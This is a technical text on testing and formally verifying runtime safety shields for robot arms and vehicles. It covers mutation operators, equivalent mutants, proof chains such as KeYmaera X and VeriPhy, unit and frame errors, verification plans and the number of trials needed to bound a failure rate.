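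### Mutation operators for robots

A *mutation operator* is a rule for making mutants, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (dos Santos, Hallé and Petrillo, 2025) explains why the usual operators work poorly on robot programs. These programs contain little arithmetic and many text commands, so a random edit may turn "pick" into "pic", which the robot rejects at once. Other edits ask for impossible motions, such as placing a box below the floor.

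Their own operators change the robot's commands and sensor readings. Some reverse a direction, skip a command or carry it out twice, and others flip the sign of a measured distance or add noise to it. Another turns "move forward *by* a distance" into "move forward *to* a position", the same confusion of relative and absolute targets that a user found in robosuite. None of the operators changes a unit or delays a measurement, so testing a shield requires more of them, and ROBODX's lists of timing and transform faults would be a good source.

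The researchers made 26 mutants of a simulated pick-and-place program and ran the tests five times on each. They report mutation scores of 77% to 81% in the text but 85% to 92% in the results table. Both ranges correspond to whole numbers of killed mutants out of 26, so either could be right. They also cite an earlier tool, ROSMutation, which changes details such as topic names and queue sizes in ROS code and had a score of about 41% on 1,260 mutants. Dos Santos and colleagues say the software-testing literature typically treats a score above 80% as good, but they did not check whether a higher score means that the tests find more real faults in robots.

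A mutant can also change the messages between programs instead of the code. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes this for self-driving cars, where separate modules handle perception, planning and control. A mutation operator might delete a detected object from the perception module's messages, add one that isn't there or move its bounding box. It can act for a limited time, such as hiding an obstacle only between the second and third second of a drive. Shin would derive the operators from a hazard analysis, which lists the control actions that could cause an accident and what could lead to them. The paper includes no experiments.

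The effect of such a fault on a shield depends on when it occurs. Suppose the plane disappears from the messages for one 50 ms step while the policy pushes the hand at 0.50 m/s. A hand at 0.50 m moves to 0.525 m, and the shield then slows it as usual, but a hand at 0.59 m moves to 0.615 m, past the plane. Shin would call the mutant *weakly killed* in the first case, because the control output changed but the safety outcome did not, and *strongly killed* in the second.

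### Eight faults in the running example

The hand and the plane can serve as a small mutation test. Assume that the policy sends displacements per step, as OpenVLA does, and that the correct shield multiplies them by 20 to get speeds. The limit of 0.60 m comes from the forward-facing camera of the earlier example, 0.50 m ahead of the base. Each mutant has one of these changes:

1. The shield multiplies the limit by 1,000, giving millimetres.
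2. The shield multiplies the hand's position by 1,000.
3. The shield treats each displacement as a speed.
4. The shield turns the plane's normal by 30 degrees and stores the plane by a point on it.
5. The shield inverts the camera's transform, subtracting 0.50 m instead of adding it.
6. The shield uses a hand position that is 200 ms old.
7. The shield uses the origin as the hand's position whenever no position arrives.
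8. The motor controller also accepts commands from a remote-control program, which the shield does not check.

These tests come from the previous section. The *measurement* test uses marked points and one known motion. The *scene* test shifts the hand and the plane 0.10 m forward, rotates them by 90 degrees about the base, and compares both h and the command. The *state* test compares the shield's hand position with the one the robot reports. The *pass-through* test replays an approach at 0.10 m/s and a fast retreat. The *missing input* test cuts off the position input. The *forced violation* test pushes the hand toward the plane at 0.50 m/s, once through the policy's channel and once from the remote-control program.

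| Seeded fault | Measurement | Scene | State | Pass-through | Missing input | Forced violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in millimetres | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Position in millimetres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Action scale | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Rotated normal | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Inverted transform | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| 200 ms delay | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
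| Default to origin | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Bypass | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Without forced violations, the other five tests kill six of the eight mutants, a mutation score of 75%. Adding forced violations raises the score to 100%. The score understates this improvement because it gives all faults equal weight, and both of the additional mutants let the hand through the plane. With the rotated normal, the hand crosses in less than half a second, whereas a position in millimetres or an inverted transform only stops this robot from working.

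The forced-violation test alone kills only five mutants, because a shield that stops the robot from approaching the plane also stops it from crossing, and so passes. Adding the pass-through test raises the total to seven, and the missing-input test raises it to eight. Those three tests would be a reasonable first set for this shield, and the others would help locate the fault. If the forced-violation test also required the hand to be near 0.588 m after one second, where a correct shield puts it, it would kill the two blocking mutants as well.

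Some entries depend on how carefully the tester runs the test. At 0.50 m/s, the hand moves 25 mm per step. With the faulty action scale and a start at 0.50 m, it stops after four steps exactly on the plane, where h is zero, and the test would pass despite the fault. From 0.51 m, the hand goes past the plane to 0.61 m and the test fails, so the tester should use several starting points.

When the hand starts at 0.50 m, the 200 ms delay causes an overshoot so small that a sensor with a 2 mm error could miss it. Starting at 0.35 m or farther back raises the overshoot to about 3.4 mm, because the hand then reaches full speed before the shield begins to slow it.

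The mutant that defaults to the origin resembles ROBODX's missing speed cap. As long as positions keep arriving, it behaves exactly like the correct shield, even in a forced-violation test. To kill it, a test must also inject a second fault, the loss of the position. The bypass mutant also survives any number of forced violations sent through the policy's channel, because the shield handles those correctly.

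A score of 100% is weak evidence about faults outside the list, and this list contains the faults that the tests were designed to find. A ninth mutant could return the policy's original action whenever the solver finds no solution. All six tests would pass on this mutant, because the hand in this example can always stand still or back away, so a solution always exists. The score would then drop to 89%. The SPARK runs produced "No Solution" messages, so this case probably needs its own test.

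dos Santos and colleagues also propose *physical mutants*, which are small, controlled changes to the real equipment, such as a slightly misaligned fixture or a limited delay in the motors. For a shield, an engineer could turn the camera by 5 degrees on its mount without recalibrating it and check whether the tests notice.

### Equivalent mutants

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. Testers call these *equivalent mutants* and leave them out of the score. In the pick-and-place program, turning the arm by 91 degrees instead of 90 may still put the box in the right place, and dos Santos and colleagues count that as equivalent. But at a reach of 0.80 m, the extra degree moves the hand by 14 mm, which may be too much for a shield with a margin of a few millimetres.

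Deciding whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no program can do it correctly for every mutant. Suppose a shield in Python computes min(cap, v), and a mutant computes min(v, cap). The two differ when the cap is NaN, as an earlier example showed, but they agree for all ordinary numbers, so a reviewer might well dismiss the mutant as equivalent. A missing-input test that sends NaN would reveal the difference.

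Equivalent mutants can distort a score severely, as Dan's check of the ROBODX checker illustrates. Dan combined 186 wrong edits, some in the wrong part of the program and some random changes to a number, with correct repairs. The checker rejected 54 of the results and accepted 132, which would be a mutation score of 29%. Dan then went through the accepted ones by hand:

- 54 edits had changed no file.
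- 64 had changed only code that the robot does not use, such as a status counter.
- 12 had changed the robot's behaviour but still met every stated requirement.
- 2 had broken a requirement.

Without the first three groups, the checker caught 54 of 56 edits (96%). It missed two edits that left the robot spinning in place at its goal, because the test for whether the robot had stopped checked only its forward speed. Sorting 132 survivors by hand thus exposed one real gap in the tests. Mutation testing typically helps in this way, since a survivor points to a specific missing check.

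A mutant may also appear to behave differently by chance. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests mutants of the neural networks that robots use to detect objects. It runs each version several times and counts a mutant as killed only if a statistical test finds a significant difference. Testing a shield on recorded data does not require repeated runs, but forcing a violation on a real arm does, especially when the overshoot is as small as 1.3 mm.

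Shin suggests treating a mutant as equivalent if it doesn't change the control output in any test, on the grounds that the system's safety mechanisms absorb the fault. Shin presents this rule as an approximation, and it can be badly wrong for a shield. If the policy behaves well in every test, deleting the whole shield doesn't change the commands either, so the rule would classify the deletion as harmless. Before using the rule, a tester should confirm that the intact shield intervenes in at least some of the tests.

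## What a formal proof of a shield covers

The tests described so far each run a shield on chosen inputs. A formal proof can cover every input, including combinations nobody thought to test, but only for the exact statement it proves.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) separates two things an engineer needs to establish about a safety monitor. *Validation* shows that the monitor enforces the property people intended. *Verification* shows that the compiled code does what the monitor's specification describes. In the running example, a shield with its limit at 0.70 m instead of 0.60 m fails validation, but it can pass verification if its code correctly keeps the hand behind 0.70 m. A shield with the right limit fails verification if its code subtracts in the wrong order.

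One chain of proofs uses three tools, KeYmaera X, ModelPlex and VeriPhy, to connect a model of the robot's motion to machine code.

### A proof about a model

KeYmaera X is a *theorem prover*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It proves claims about *hybrid systems*, which combine a computer's step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes the logic it uses. A safety claim has the form P → [α]Q, which means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after every possible run of the system α.

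In Platzer's example, the claim to prove is that a ball starting at height H always stays between the ground and H. The claim is false as first written, because the ball could start by moving upward. It holds with the added assumptions of zero starting speed, downward gravity and a bounce that loses no energy. Trying to prove a claim can therefore expose missing assumptions about the model, but not a missing unit of measurement, because every variable in this logic is a plain real number.

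Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a deliberately simple car. Its position p must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. It may choose any v for which:

p + T·v > 0

The proof is by induction over the intervals. After t ≤ T seconds, the car is at p + t·v, which lies between p and p + T·v. Both are positive, so the car's position is positive throughout the interval and at the start of the next one. It therefore stays positive however long the car drives.

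The same rule applies to the hand and the plane if p is the remaining distance and a negative v means approach. With T = 0.05 s and 0.10 m remaining, it permits any approach slower than 2 m/s, which is ten times the running example's cap. Like the running example, it assumes that the hand can stop instantly.

For their actual case study, in which a neural network drives a car on a highway, Prebet and colleagues use a model with acceleration, limited braking and a second car. They compared this model with the simulator that came with the case study and found that the simulator didn't match the written specification. A network trained in such a simulator can learn behaviour that is unsafe under the specification. Writing a precise model revealed this validation problem.

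### From the model to machine code

ModelPlex turns the proven model into a check that a robot can run. For the simple car, it derives this condition, where a superscript plus marks a value after the controller has run:

p⁺ = p and p + T·v⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

The controller must leave the position variable unchanged, pick a permitted velocity and reset the clock that times the next interval. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the model allows any action meeting the condition. The check uses only the controller's input and output, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody has analysed.

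*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) builds the check into an executable program. In each cycle, the program gets an action from the unverified controller, runs the check, and substitutes a proven fallback if the check fails. It then sends the action to the motors, reads the sensors and tests whether the new readings still fit the model.

A computer can't store most real numbers exactly, so VeriPhy replaces each one with an interval whose ends are 32-bit integers. A comparison can then come out true, false or unknown. Suppose a distance is between 29 and 31 mm and the proposed motion would use up 30 mm. The remainder is between −1 and 1 mm, so the comparison with zero is unknown, and the program uses the fallback as it would if the comparison were false. If the distance is between 31 and 33 mm, the remainder is at least 1 mm and the action passes. A result too large for 32 bits becomes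 a marker for infinity instead of wrapping around to the opposite sign.

Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever this arithmetic gives "true" or "false", the same answer holds for the real numbers inside the intervals. A separately proven compiler for the language CakeML then produces the machine code.

| Link | What the proof establishes | What engineers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model, in KeYmaera X | Every run of the model stays safe | The model fits the robot |
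| Run-time check, from ModelPlex | Every action that passes is one the model allows | The numbers in the check are the model's quantities |
| Interval arithmetic | "True" and "false" are correct for real numbers | Each true value lies in its interval |
| Machine code, from CakeML | The program carries out the check and the fallback | The sensor and motor drivers, and the compiler's assumptions about the machine |

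Engineers call everything in the last column, together with the proof tools, the *trusted base*. The tools include the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), a hand-written parser and an arithmetic solver. Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the unverified controller can't overwrite the shield's memory. To reduce their dependence on KeYmaera X, they exported its proofs and rechecked them with a separate, verified program, which took 6.5 seconds for their main example. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a page about the project, mentions later work that aims to make the resulting programs more robust and support more kinds of model.

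The proof only partly covers timing. The program clears unused memory in every cycle to make its running time predictable, but no theorem bounds that time. If a cycle exceeds its time limit, the test of the sensor readings fails and the program raises an alarm.

Six external functions wrap the drivers, reading the sensors, commanding the motors and so on. A specification of about 150 lines describes what each function should do, and it requires the sensor function to return the true values. The user writes the sensor function, and the published example of it has a misspelled array name. Any compiler would catch that error, but it would not catch a sensor function that returned values in centimetres instead of the expected unit.

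### Two metres or 200 centimetres

If the simple car is at p = 2 m with T = 0.5 s and the policy proposes v = −6 m/s, then p + T·v = 2 − 3 = −1. The check rejects the action because the car could end up a metre past its limit. If the position arrives in centimetres as 200, the check computes 200 − 3 = 197 and accepts the same action.

The theorem is still true, and a car 200 m from its limit can safely drive at −6 m/s for half a second. But the theorem assumes that p is this car's position in the same length unit that v uses. That assumption is false here, so the theorem gives no guarantee about this car.

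The rest of the chain doesn't help. VeriPhy would store the reading as the interval from 200 to 200 and find 197 > 0 definitely true, and the machine code would carry out that decision faithfully. Prebet and colleagues also describe a way to prove in advance that every output of a network satisfies the check, so that the car needs no shield. That proof has the same premise about the network's input.

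The rule holds in any unit of length as long as every quantity uses the same one. If the velocity also arrives in centimetres, as −600, the check computes 200 − 300 = −100 and correctly rejects the action.

Bohrer and colleagues had to keep units consistent by hand in their robot test. Their wheeled robot measures time in milliseconds, so they gave speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, because a millimetre per second times a millisecond is a micrometre. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove toward it at up to 25 cm/s. When a deliberately faulty controller jumped to full speed near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm away and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away.

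The rule in that test lets the robot drive only if the distance is at least its top speed times the longest cycle, or 250 mm/s × 220 ms = 55,000 µm. If every component, including the motor driver, had used centimetres per second for speed, the rule's threshold would have been 25 × 220 = 5,500 µm, or 5.5 mm. The robot could then have started another cycle at full speed with only 5.5 mm left and travelled 5.5 cm. The safety margin of about 3 cm would not have covered the difference.

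### Comparing the motion with the model

The program's test of its sensor readings, which Bohrer and colleagues call the *plant monitor*, may catch such mistakes, depending on how tightly it compares the observed motion with the model. If the numbers are in the wrong unit, the two shouldn't match.

In the wheeled robot, it compares them loosely. After t milliseconds of a cycle, the new distance must be at least the speed times the time left in the cycle. Any large distance passes, however much it has changed since the last reading. With speeds in centimetres per second, a reading taken after 200 ms would raise an alarm only if it were below 25 × 20 = 500 µm, when the robot has almost no distance left.

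*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) derives a tighter comparison for noisy sensors, assuming that each reading is off by at most a known amount Δ. A pair of readings passes if the model allows motion from some position within Δ of the first reading to some position within Δ of the second. For motion at a known velocity, the change between readings may differ from velocity times elapsed time by at most 2Δ.

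In the running example, Δ is 2 mm, so the tolerance is 4 mm. The hand starts from rest and approaches at 0.20 m/s, so its position should change by 10 mm per step. In the third row, the policy instead sends 0.03 m per step and the shield reads it as 0.03 m/s.

| Fault | Change in one step | Does the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position in millimetres | 10 instead of 0.010 | Yes, after one step |
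| Limit in millimetres | As expected | Never |
| Action scale 20 times too large | 30 mm instead of 1.5 mm | Yes, after one step |
| Hand's x axis reversed | 10 mm the wrong way | Yes, after one step |
| Hand position off by a constant 0.30 m | As expected | Never |
| Position frozen | None | Yes, after one step |
| Position always 200 ms old | None for four steps, then as expected | Only around sudden changes of speed |

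The comparison uses changes in position, so it can't detect a constant error in position or any error in the limit. It also can't detect a wrong unit while the robot stands still. During steady motion, it can't detect that a position is old, even though that position is 4 cm behind the hand.

The comparison between the robot's motion and the model can fail only after the robot has moved. If the car makes a small move before the dangerous one, the comparison reveals the fault in time. If its first move is the half second at −6 m/s, the reading drops from 200 to −100 instead of the predicted 197, and the alarm comes when the car is already a metre past its limit. Bohrer and colleagues guarantee safety when the fallback replaces a bad command before it reaches the motors, but they call the fallback a best effort after a mismatch between motion and model.

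Small errors can also add up. Mitsch and Platzer prove that readings that pass every pairwise check can still drift from the prediction by 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps. If Δ is 2 mm, the drift can reach 84 mm after 20 steps (one second), which is most of the hand's starting distance from the plane. Their remedy carries the range of possible true positions forward and narrows it with each reading. In one example, an aircraft measures another's constant speed of 0.5 to within 0.1. The pairwise check accepts two drifting readings and rejects only a larger jump at the next one, while the check that carries the range forward detects the drift.

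Such a history matters close to the plane. If the reported position freezes when the hand is 20 mm away, the cap stays at 0.04 m/s and the hand moves 2 mm per step. That is within the 4 mm tolerance, so the pairwise check never fires, and the hand reaches the plane after half a second. With a history, the predicted and reported ranges stop overlapping at the third step, when the hand is still 14 mm from the plane.

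Passing either check means only that some behaviour of the model could explain the readings. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem guarantees safety only if the controller is also safe for every true value within the error bound and the sensor errors stay within that bound. A position reading of 200 for a car at 2 m is far outside the bound, so the theorem doesn't cover the unit fault either.

### The waypoint study

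Experiments are needed to measure how often a robot's motion fits its model. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a simulated car that follows lines and arcs between waypoints. The model includes steering and acceleration, and each waypoint has a minimum and maximum speed.

The formal proof covers two theorems about a car driving to a waypoint. The first, for safety, is that the car's speed is within the limits whenever it is within a set distance of the waypoint. The second, for liveness, is that some sequence of permitted accelerations brings the car to the waypoint at a permitted speed, as long as the car is still moving forward and the waypoint is still ahead. A rule that blocked all motion would satisfy many safety theorems but not the liveness theorem. The safety proof took 279 manual interactions, and the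 prover filled in about 54,000 steps. The liveness proof took 589 interactions and about 226,000 steps.

VeriPhy turned the model into a shield, and the researchers tested it on three courses in the driving simulator AirSim. The drivers were a controller that switches between hard left and hard right, three versions of a smoother proportional-derivative (PD) controller, and human amateurs. The tolerance around each waypoint was 1 m. The table gives the failure rate of the plant monitor.

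| Course | Hard left/right | PD 1 | PD 2 | PD 3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns, medium speed | 36.8% | 8.23% | 8.5% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 18.6% | 3.95% | 6.8% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, high speed | Did not finish | 66% | 66% | 66% | 48% |

The check on the controller's own decisions failed far less often, between 0.1% and 4.7% of the time, and the researchers saw no safety violations. Their conclusion that the formal guarantees apply most of the time is true of the two slower courses. On the fast course, the physical assumptions failed 66% of the time with the PD controllers, so the guarantee held for only about a third of the drive. The evidence that the car stayed safe for the rest of the drive comes from simulation rather than the proof.

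The guarantees also assume perfect sensing, and the AirSim simulations did not include sensor errors. The planner must supply safe waypoints in the right frame, with x pointing forward and y pointing left. If its y axis pointed right, it would send the mirror image of every waypoint and curve. The model's conditions are the same for left and right, so the car could pass both checks while driving the mirrored route.

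### Code generated from a specification

VeriPhy's chain used three theorem provers. Scott and colleagues aimed to get much of the benefit with less effort for Copilot, a language NASA engineers use to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. They built their tool, CopilotVerifier, in just under a year. Copilot translates each monitor into C code, and CopilotVerifier proves each translation correct separately, so nobody has to prove the whole translator correct.

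The tool simulates one step of the C program with symbols in place of numbers and passes the resulting formulas to an automatic solver. The solver must prove that the specification and the program start in matching states, that a step from matching states leads to matching states, and that both raise the same alarms with the same values. By induction, the two behave alike on every sequence of inputs.

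Running the tool on Copilot's own test examples exposed several bugs in the translator, which its developers have since fixed. Some caused unsafe memory access, and others produced wrong C code or code that behaved differently from the specification. In one, the sign function returned 1 for zero in the C code but 0 in the specification. A shield that uses this function to find the direction of motion would treat a stationary hand as moving forward.

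Their introductory example, a thermostat, shows a limit of verification. A temperature probe sends a byte from 0 to 255, which the specification converts to a temperature from −50 to 100 °C, so a byte of 150 means 38.2 °C. CopilotVerifier proves that the C code performs this conversion. If someone installs a probe with a range from −40 to 125 °C, the same byte means 57.1 °C, but the code still computes 38.2 °C and the proof is still valid, because it doesn't cover which probe is installed.

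Scott and colleagues also verified a monitor that warns when a drone gets too close to other aircraft. The monitor represents three relative positions, three relative speeds, and four distance and time thresholds as plain numbers without units. They combined the proof of the C code with randomised tests for crashes, time and memory use for monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center.

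CopilotVerifier leaves more to trust than VeriPhy does. It analyses the C code as Clang compiles it with optimisation off, so users who turn optimisation on for the robot have to trust Clang to preserve the program's behaviour. VeriPhy also uses intervals to account for rounding, while CopilotVerifier treats floating-point operations as black boxes by default. It proves that the specification and the program apply the same operations in the same order, but not that the rounded result is close to the exact real-number result.

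Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020), in *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, use a similar approach for Lola, another monitoring language. Their compiler adds annotations to the Rust code it generates, and a separate tool uses them to prove that the code computes the right output, terminates and has no memory faults. For every specification they tried, they either obtained a proof or found an error in the specification.

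One example specification raises an alarm if a drone's altitude is below 200 for three steps in a row, but the altitude is an integer with no unit. If 200 is meant in metres and the sensor reports feet, a drone at 70 m reports about 230 and triggers no alarm. The specification also substitutes 0 for readings that don't exist yet. Zero counts as too low but not as too high, so at the start this makes the low-altitude alarm more likely and the high-altitude alarm less likely. The proof covers this behaviour as written, whether or not anyone intended it.

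### Filters that solve an optimisation problem

These projects verify monitors that calculate and compare a few quantities. A barrier-function filter also runs an optimiser, which is a larger and more complicated program. A design like VeriPhy's could avoid the need to verify the optimiser by treating it as part of the unverified controller and checking its answer.

Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The Caltech filter has to find joint velocities that satisfy several hundred limits at once, while a checker only has to substitute the proposed velocities into each inequality and see whether it holds. If the optimiser fails and returns leftover numbers, the checker rejects any that break a limit, regardless of the status code.

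The checker can't verify that the optimiser's answer is the safe command closest to the policy's, so a faulty optimiser could still make the robot slow or useless. The checker also needs a fallback with its own proof. Like any second check, it misses errors in data it shares with the first.

### Units and frames as premises of the proof

The unit and frame types described earlier could make the hidden premise explicit. VeriPhy's specification requires the sensor function to return the true value as a bare number. A typed specification could require the number, in centimetres, to be within Δ of the hand's distance from the plane along the base frame's x axis at the timestamped time.

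The shield would take a distance in metres, so the program would need a small function, with its own proof, to convert from centimetres. With this conversion, the car's check computes 0.01 × 200 − 3 = −1 and rejects the action.

Frames and timestamps can enter the theorem as error bounds. Suppose the displacement in a transform is wrong by at most δ and its angle by at most φ radians, the measured point is a distance r from the sensor, and the reading is at most a seconds old. If V is the highest speed between hand and plane, the reported distance exceeds the true one by at most:

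e = Δ + δ + r·φ + V·a

The shield can use this e in the earlier margin rule, v ≤ 2(h − e), where h is the reported distance. The true distance is at least h − e, so every permitted command also satisfies the original rule, and the original proof applies. For example, e is 29 mm if Δ = 2 mm, δ = 5 mm, the angle error is half a degree at 0.8 m (7 mm), and the delay is 30 ms at 0.5 m/s (15 mm). At a reported distance of 0.10 m, the cap on v then falls from 0.20 to 0.142 m/s.

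This replaces an unstated assumption with four numbers that an engineer has to justify, because the theorem doesn't establish them. The engineer still has to confirm that the driver returns centimetres, that the camera's position matches the transform, and that the clocks are synchronized.

The sensor's error must also stay within Δ on every reading, which is a strong requirement. The laser sensor on VeriPhy's wheeled robot is accurate to within 3 cm, but at its typical indoor range of 2 m it detects only about 94% of obstacles. A missed obstacle can put the reported distance off by far more than 3 cm. A Δ large enough to cover such errors would stop the robot nearly everywhere.

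## Designing a verification plan for a shield

A verification plan restates each premise of the shield's guarantee as a claim that a measurement could contradict. For each claim, it lists an owner, the type of evidence and the remaining uncertainty. For example, the error bound e combines errors from the sensor, the transform and the delay, and each needs an owner who can justify its value. The engineer who calibrated the camera can do this for the transform, but probably not for how old a position is when the shield reads it.

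### From premises to claims

"The position is true and current" is too vague to test. Applying the earlier error budget (2 mm for the sensor, 12 mm for the transform and 15 mm for 30 ms of delay) turns it into the first claim in this table, which can be tested.

| Claim | Owner | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported distance to the plane exceeds the true one by at most 29 mm | Calibration engineer | Marked points; comparison with the robot's own state during motion | Someone may knock the camera later |
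| Position, limit and speed use metres, seconds and the base frame | Software lead | Unit and frame types; one known motion | People type the limit into a file by hand |
| Shield and motor controller read an action alike | Policy team | A convention tag that both programs check; a measured motion | Tests of translation say nothing about rotation |
| Every motor command comes from the shield | System integrator | Access rules in the motor controller; a forced violation from a second program | A maintenance mode may open another route |
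| A new command arrives every 50 ms | Platform engineer | Longest cycle under full load; a timeout in the motor controller | Real load may exceed the test load |
| The hand can stop safely from every permitted state | Control engineer | Stopping distances at full speed with the heaviest object | Brakes wear, and obstacles may move |
| The hand moves no farther per step than the model predicts | Control engineer | Measured tracking error | Contact with an object changes the motion |
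| The hazard begins at 0.60 m | Workplace operator | A measurement on site | Someone may move the hazard |

The last claim requires validation, because a shield that perfectly guards the wrong plane still satisfies the other seven. Each claim has one owner, even when several people supply the evidence. The policy team owns the claim about what an action means, because it decides when to retrain the policy, and retraining can change that meaning without anyone else noticing.

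### The plan for the hand and the plane

With the 29 mm margin, the shield enforces v ≤ 2(h − 0.029), so the reported position never exceeds 0.571 m. The expected test results also change, because the shield now leaves an approach at 0.10 m/s unchanged only up to 0.521 m, instead of 0.55 m.

| Part of the plan | Content | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interface: hand position | Fingertip, in metres along the base's x axis, between 0 and 0.85, with the time of the joint reading, at most 30 ms old | Fallback |
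| Interface: limit | Same unit and frame, between 0.30 and 0.80, with the calibration's version and date | Refuse to start |
| Interface: action | Fingertip displacement in metres per 50 ms step, relative to the present position, at most 0.025 along each axis | Refuse to start if the tags differ; fallback if a value is out of range |
| Static checks | Unit and frame types; a search for other programs that publish motor commands | Reject the code change |
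| Tests | Marked points, shifted scenes, missing and old inputs, a replayed task, forced violations at 0.50 m/s from several starting points and through both channels | Block the release |
| Proof | The induction with h − 0.029 in place of h, and a check that rounding cannot turn a rejection into an approval | Correct the rule or its assumptions |
| Start-up self-test | Stored inputs, one marked point, one short motion, and h at least 0.029 | Keep the motors off |
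| Run-time monitoring | Age of data, motion against model, solver status, cycle time, count of actions checked and executed | Fallback and alarm |

The range limit on actions can reveal a change of convention. If a new policy sends speeds instead of displacements, its first command of 0.50 m/s would be read as 0.50 m, which is 20 times the permitted displacement. A slow command of 0.02 m/s would still pass, so the convention tag and the measured motion are still necessary.

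People will skip a self-test that takes minutes. A shorter one can give the shield three stored inputs: a 0.50 m/s push from 0.50 m, which it must cut to 0.142 m/s; a retreat, which it must let through; and a message without a position, which must trigger the fallback. The arm then touches a mark in the camera's view and moves 5 mm in free space while the camera measures the motion. If the action scale were wrong by a factor of 20, the arm would move 100 mm or 0.25 mm instead, so even a rough measurement would reveal the error.

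For the log, Or proposes recording each decision with the proposed action, estimated state, active limits, evidence and any fallback. Adding the policy, configuration and calibration versions would let an investigator recompute the decision later.

### What to retest after a change

A shield's proof does not depend on the policy. The aviation standard for such systems, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), allows developers to upgrade the guarded controller after certification with few changes to the approval. But this works only if the new controller's outputs mean the same thing as the old one's, and the LeRobot and π0.5 examples show how easily that meaning changes.

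| Change | What it can break | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained policy | Scale, normalisation or meaning of an action | Convention tag, measured motion, a replayed task from the new policy, one forced violation |
| Camera moved or knocked | Camera transform | Recalibration, then three marked points and a forced violation toward the plane |
| New calibration | Camera transform, even if nothing moved | Three marked points that the calibration did not use, and a comparison with the old values |
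| New gripper | Tool length, shape, load and stopping distance | Fingertip position in two orientations, stopping distance with the heaviest object, replayed task, forced violations |
| New software version | Any interface, default value or schedule | All automated tests, missing inputs, cycle time under load, measured motion, forced violations through both channels |
| New limit or workplace layout | Position of the hazard and room for the task | Measurement on site, replayed task, forced violation |

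A retest should record where the fingertips actually stop, as well as whether the test passed. Suppose a new gripper is 20 mm longer and nobody updates the tool length. If the other errors happen to be near zero, the hand stops at a reported position of 0.571 m, but the real fingertips are at 0.591 m. The forced-violation test still passes, but the change has used up 20 mm of the 29 mm margin, and a later calibration error could push the fingertips across the boundary. Comparing the stopping position with the previous release's would reveal the shift.

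Software can enforce most of these triggers by storing a fingerprint of the policy, configuration and program after each successful retest, and blocking startup if any of them has changed since. If the camera gets knocked out of position, no file changes, so only the self-test's check of the marked point can detect it.

### How many trials support a failure rate

*CarryOn* shows what physical trials can establish. It trained a policy to move a carrot with no obstacles present, then put an obstacle in the way of a Franka Research 3 arm. The policy alone completed none of 20 runs without contact, while the policy with the shield completed all 20 without contact. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the shield clearly helped in this setup.

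How often it would fail is a separate question. If a shield fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A shield that fails in up to 13.9% of runs could therefore still produce this result. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires n runs without a failure, where 0.999^n ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 runs, which would take about 50 hours of robot time at one minute each. If the team planned to allow one failure, it would need roughly 4,700 runs for the same bound.

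The calculation assumes independent runs, which are hard to arrange on a bench. In a separate test of recovery from a dropped object, *CarryOn* used five positions and two orientations, with two repetitions of each combination. If the arrangement alone decided the outcome of such a test, the repetitions would add nothing, so 20 clean runs would count as 10 and the bound would be 25.9%.

*CarryOn*'s simulations suggest that the wide bound is realistic. The shielded policy, a version of π0.5 trained on safe demonstrations, violated a constraint in 6.1% of 900 episodes. At that rate, a set of 20 runs would have no violations 28% of the time.

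Repeating runs under the same conditions does not reveal a systematic fault that those conditions never trigger. Suppose 1% of the jobs in a workplace use a second gripper, and the shield fails on all of them because its tool-length setting is wrong for that gripper. A team could complete 2,995 clean runs with the first gripper and claim a failure rate below 0.1%, although the workplace's true rate is at least 1%. The statistical bound applies to jobs drawn from the same mix as the trials, and these trials included no jobs with the second gripper. A single test with that gripper would find the fault.

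### Measures to report together

The simulations also show why the violation rate should be reported alongside task completion. The shield cut violations from 52.6% to 6.1% of episodes, but the share of episodes completed without a violation barely changed, from 25.3% to 25.6%. By subtraction, episodes with neither a violation nor a completed task rose from 22.1% to 68.3%. A reader who saw only the violation rates would expect a more useful robot, though the result is still an improvement if contact is dangerous.

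The trade-off can also favour a weaker shield. On the hardest hand-avoidance task, an adapted version of AEGIS completed 29.3% of episodes without a violation, against 16.0% for *CarryOn*, but it also violated a constraint in 54.0% of episodes, against 3.3% for *CarryOn*. The better choice depends on how much worse a collision is than an unfinished task.

A report on a shield should therefore give at least these figures from the same set of runs:

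- violations, by an independent measurement, with their severity and an upper bound on the rate;
- false blocks;
- tasks completed without a violation, with and without the shield;
- the intervention rate, because runs in which the shield never had to act are weak evidence that it can;
- latency from sensor to motor, including the longest delay.

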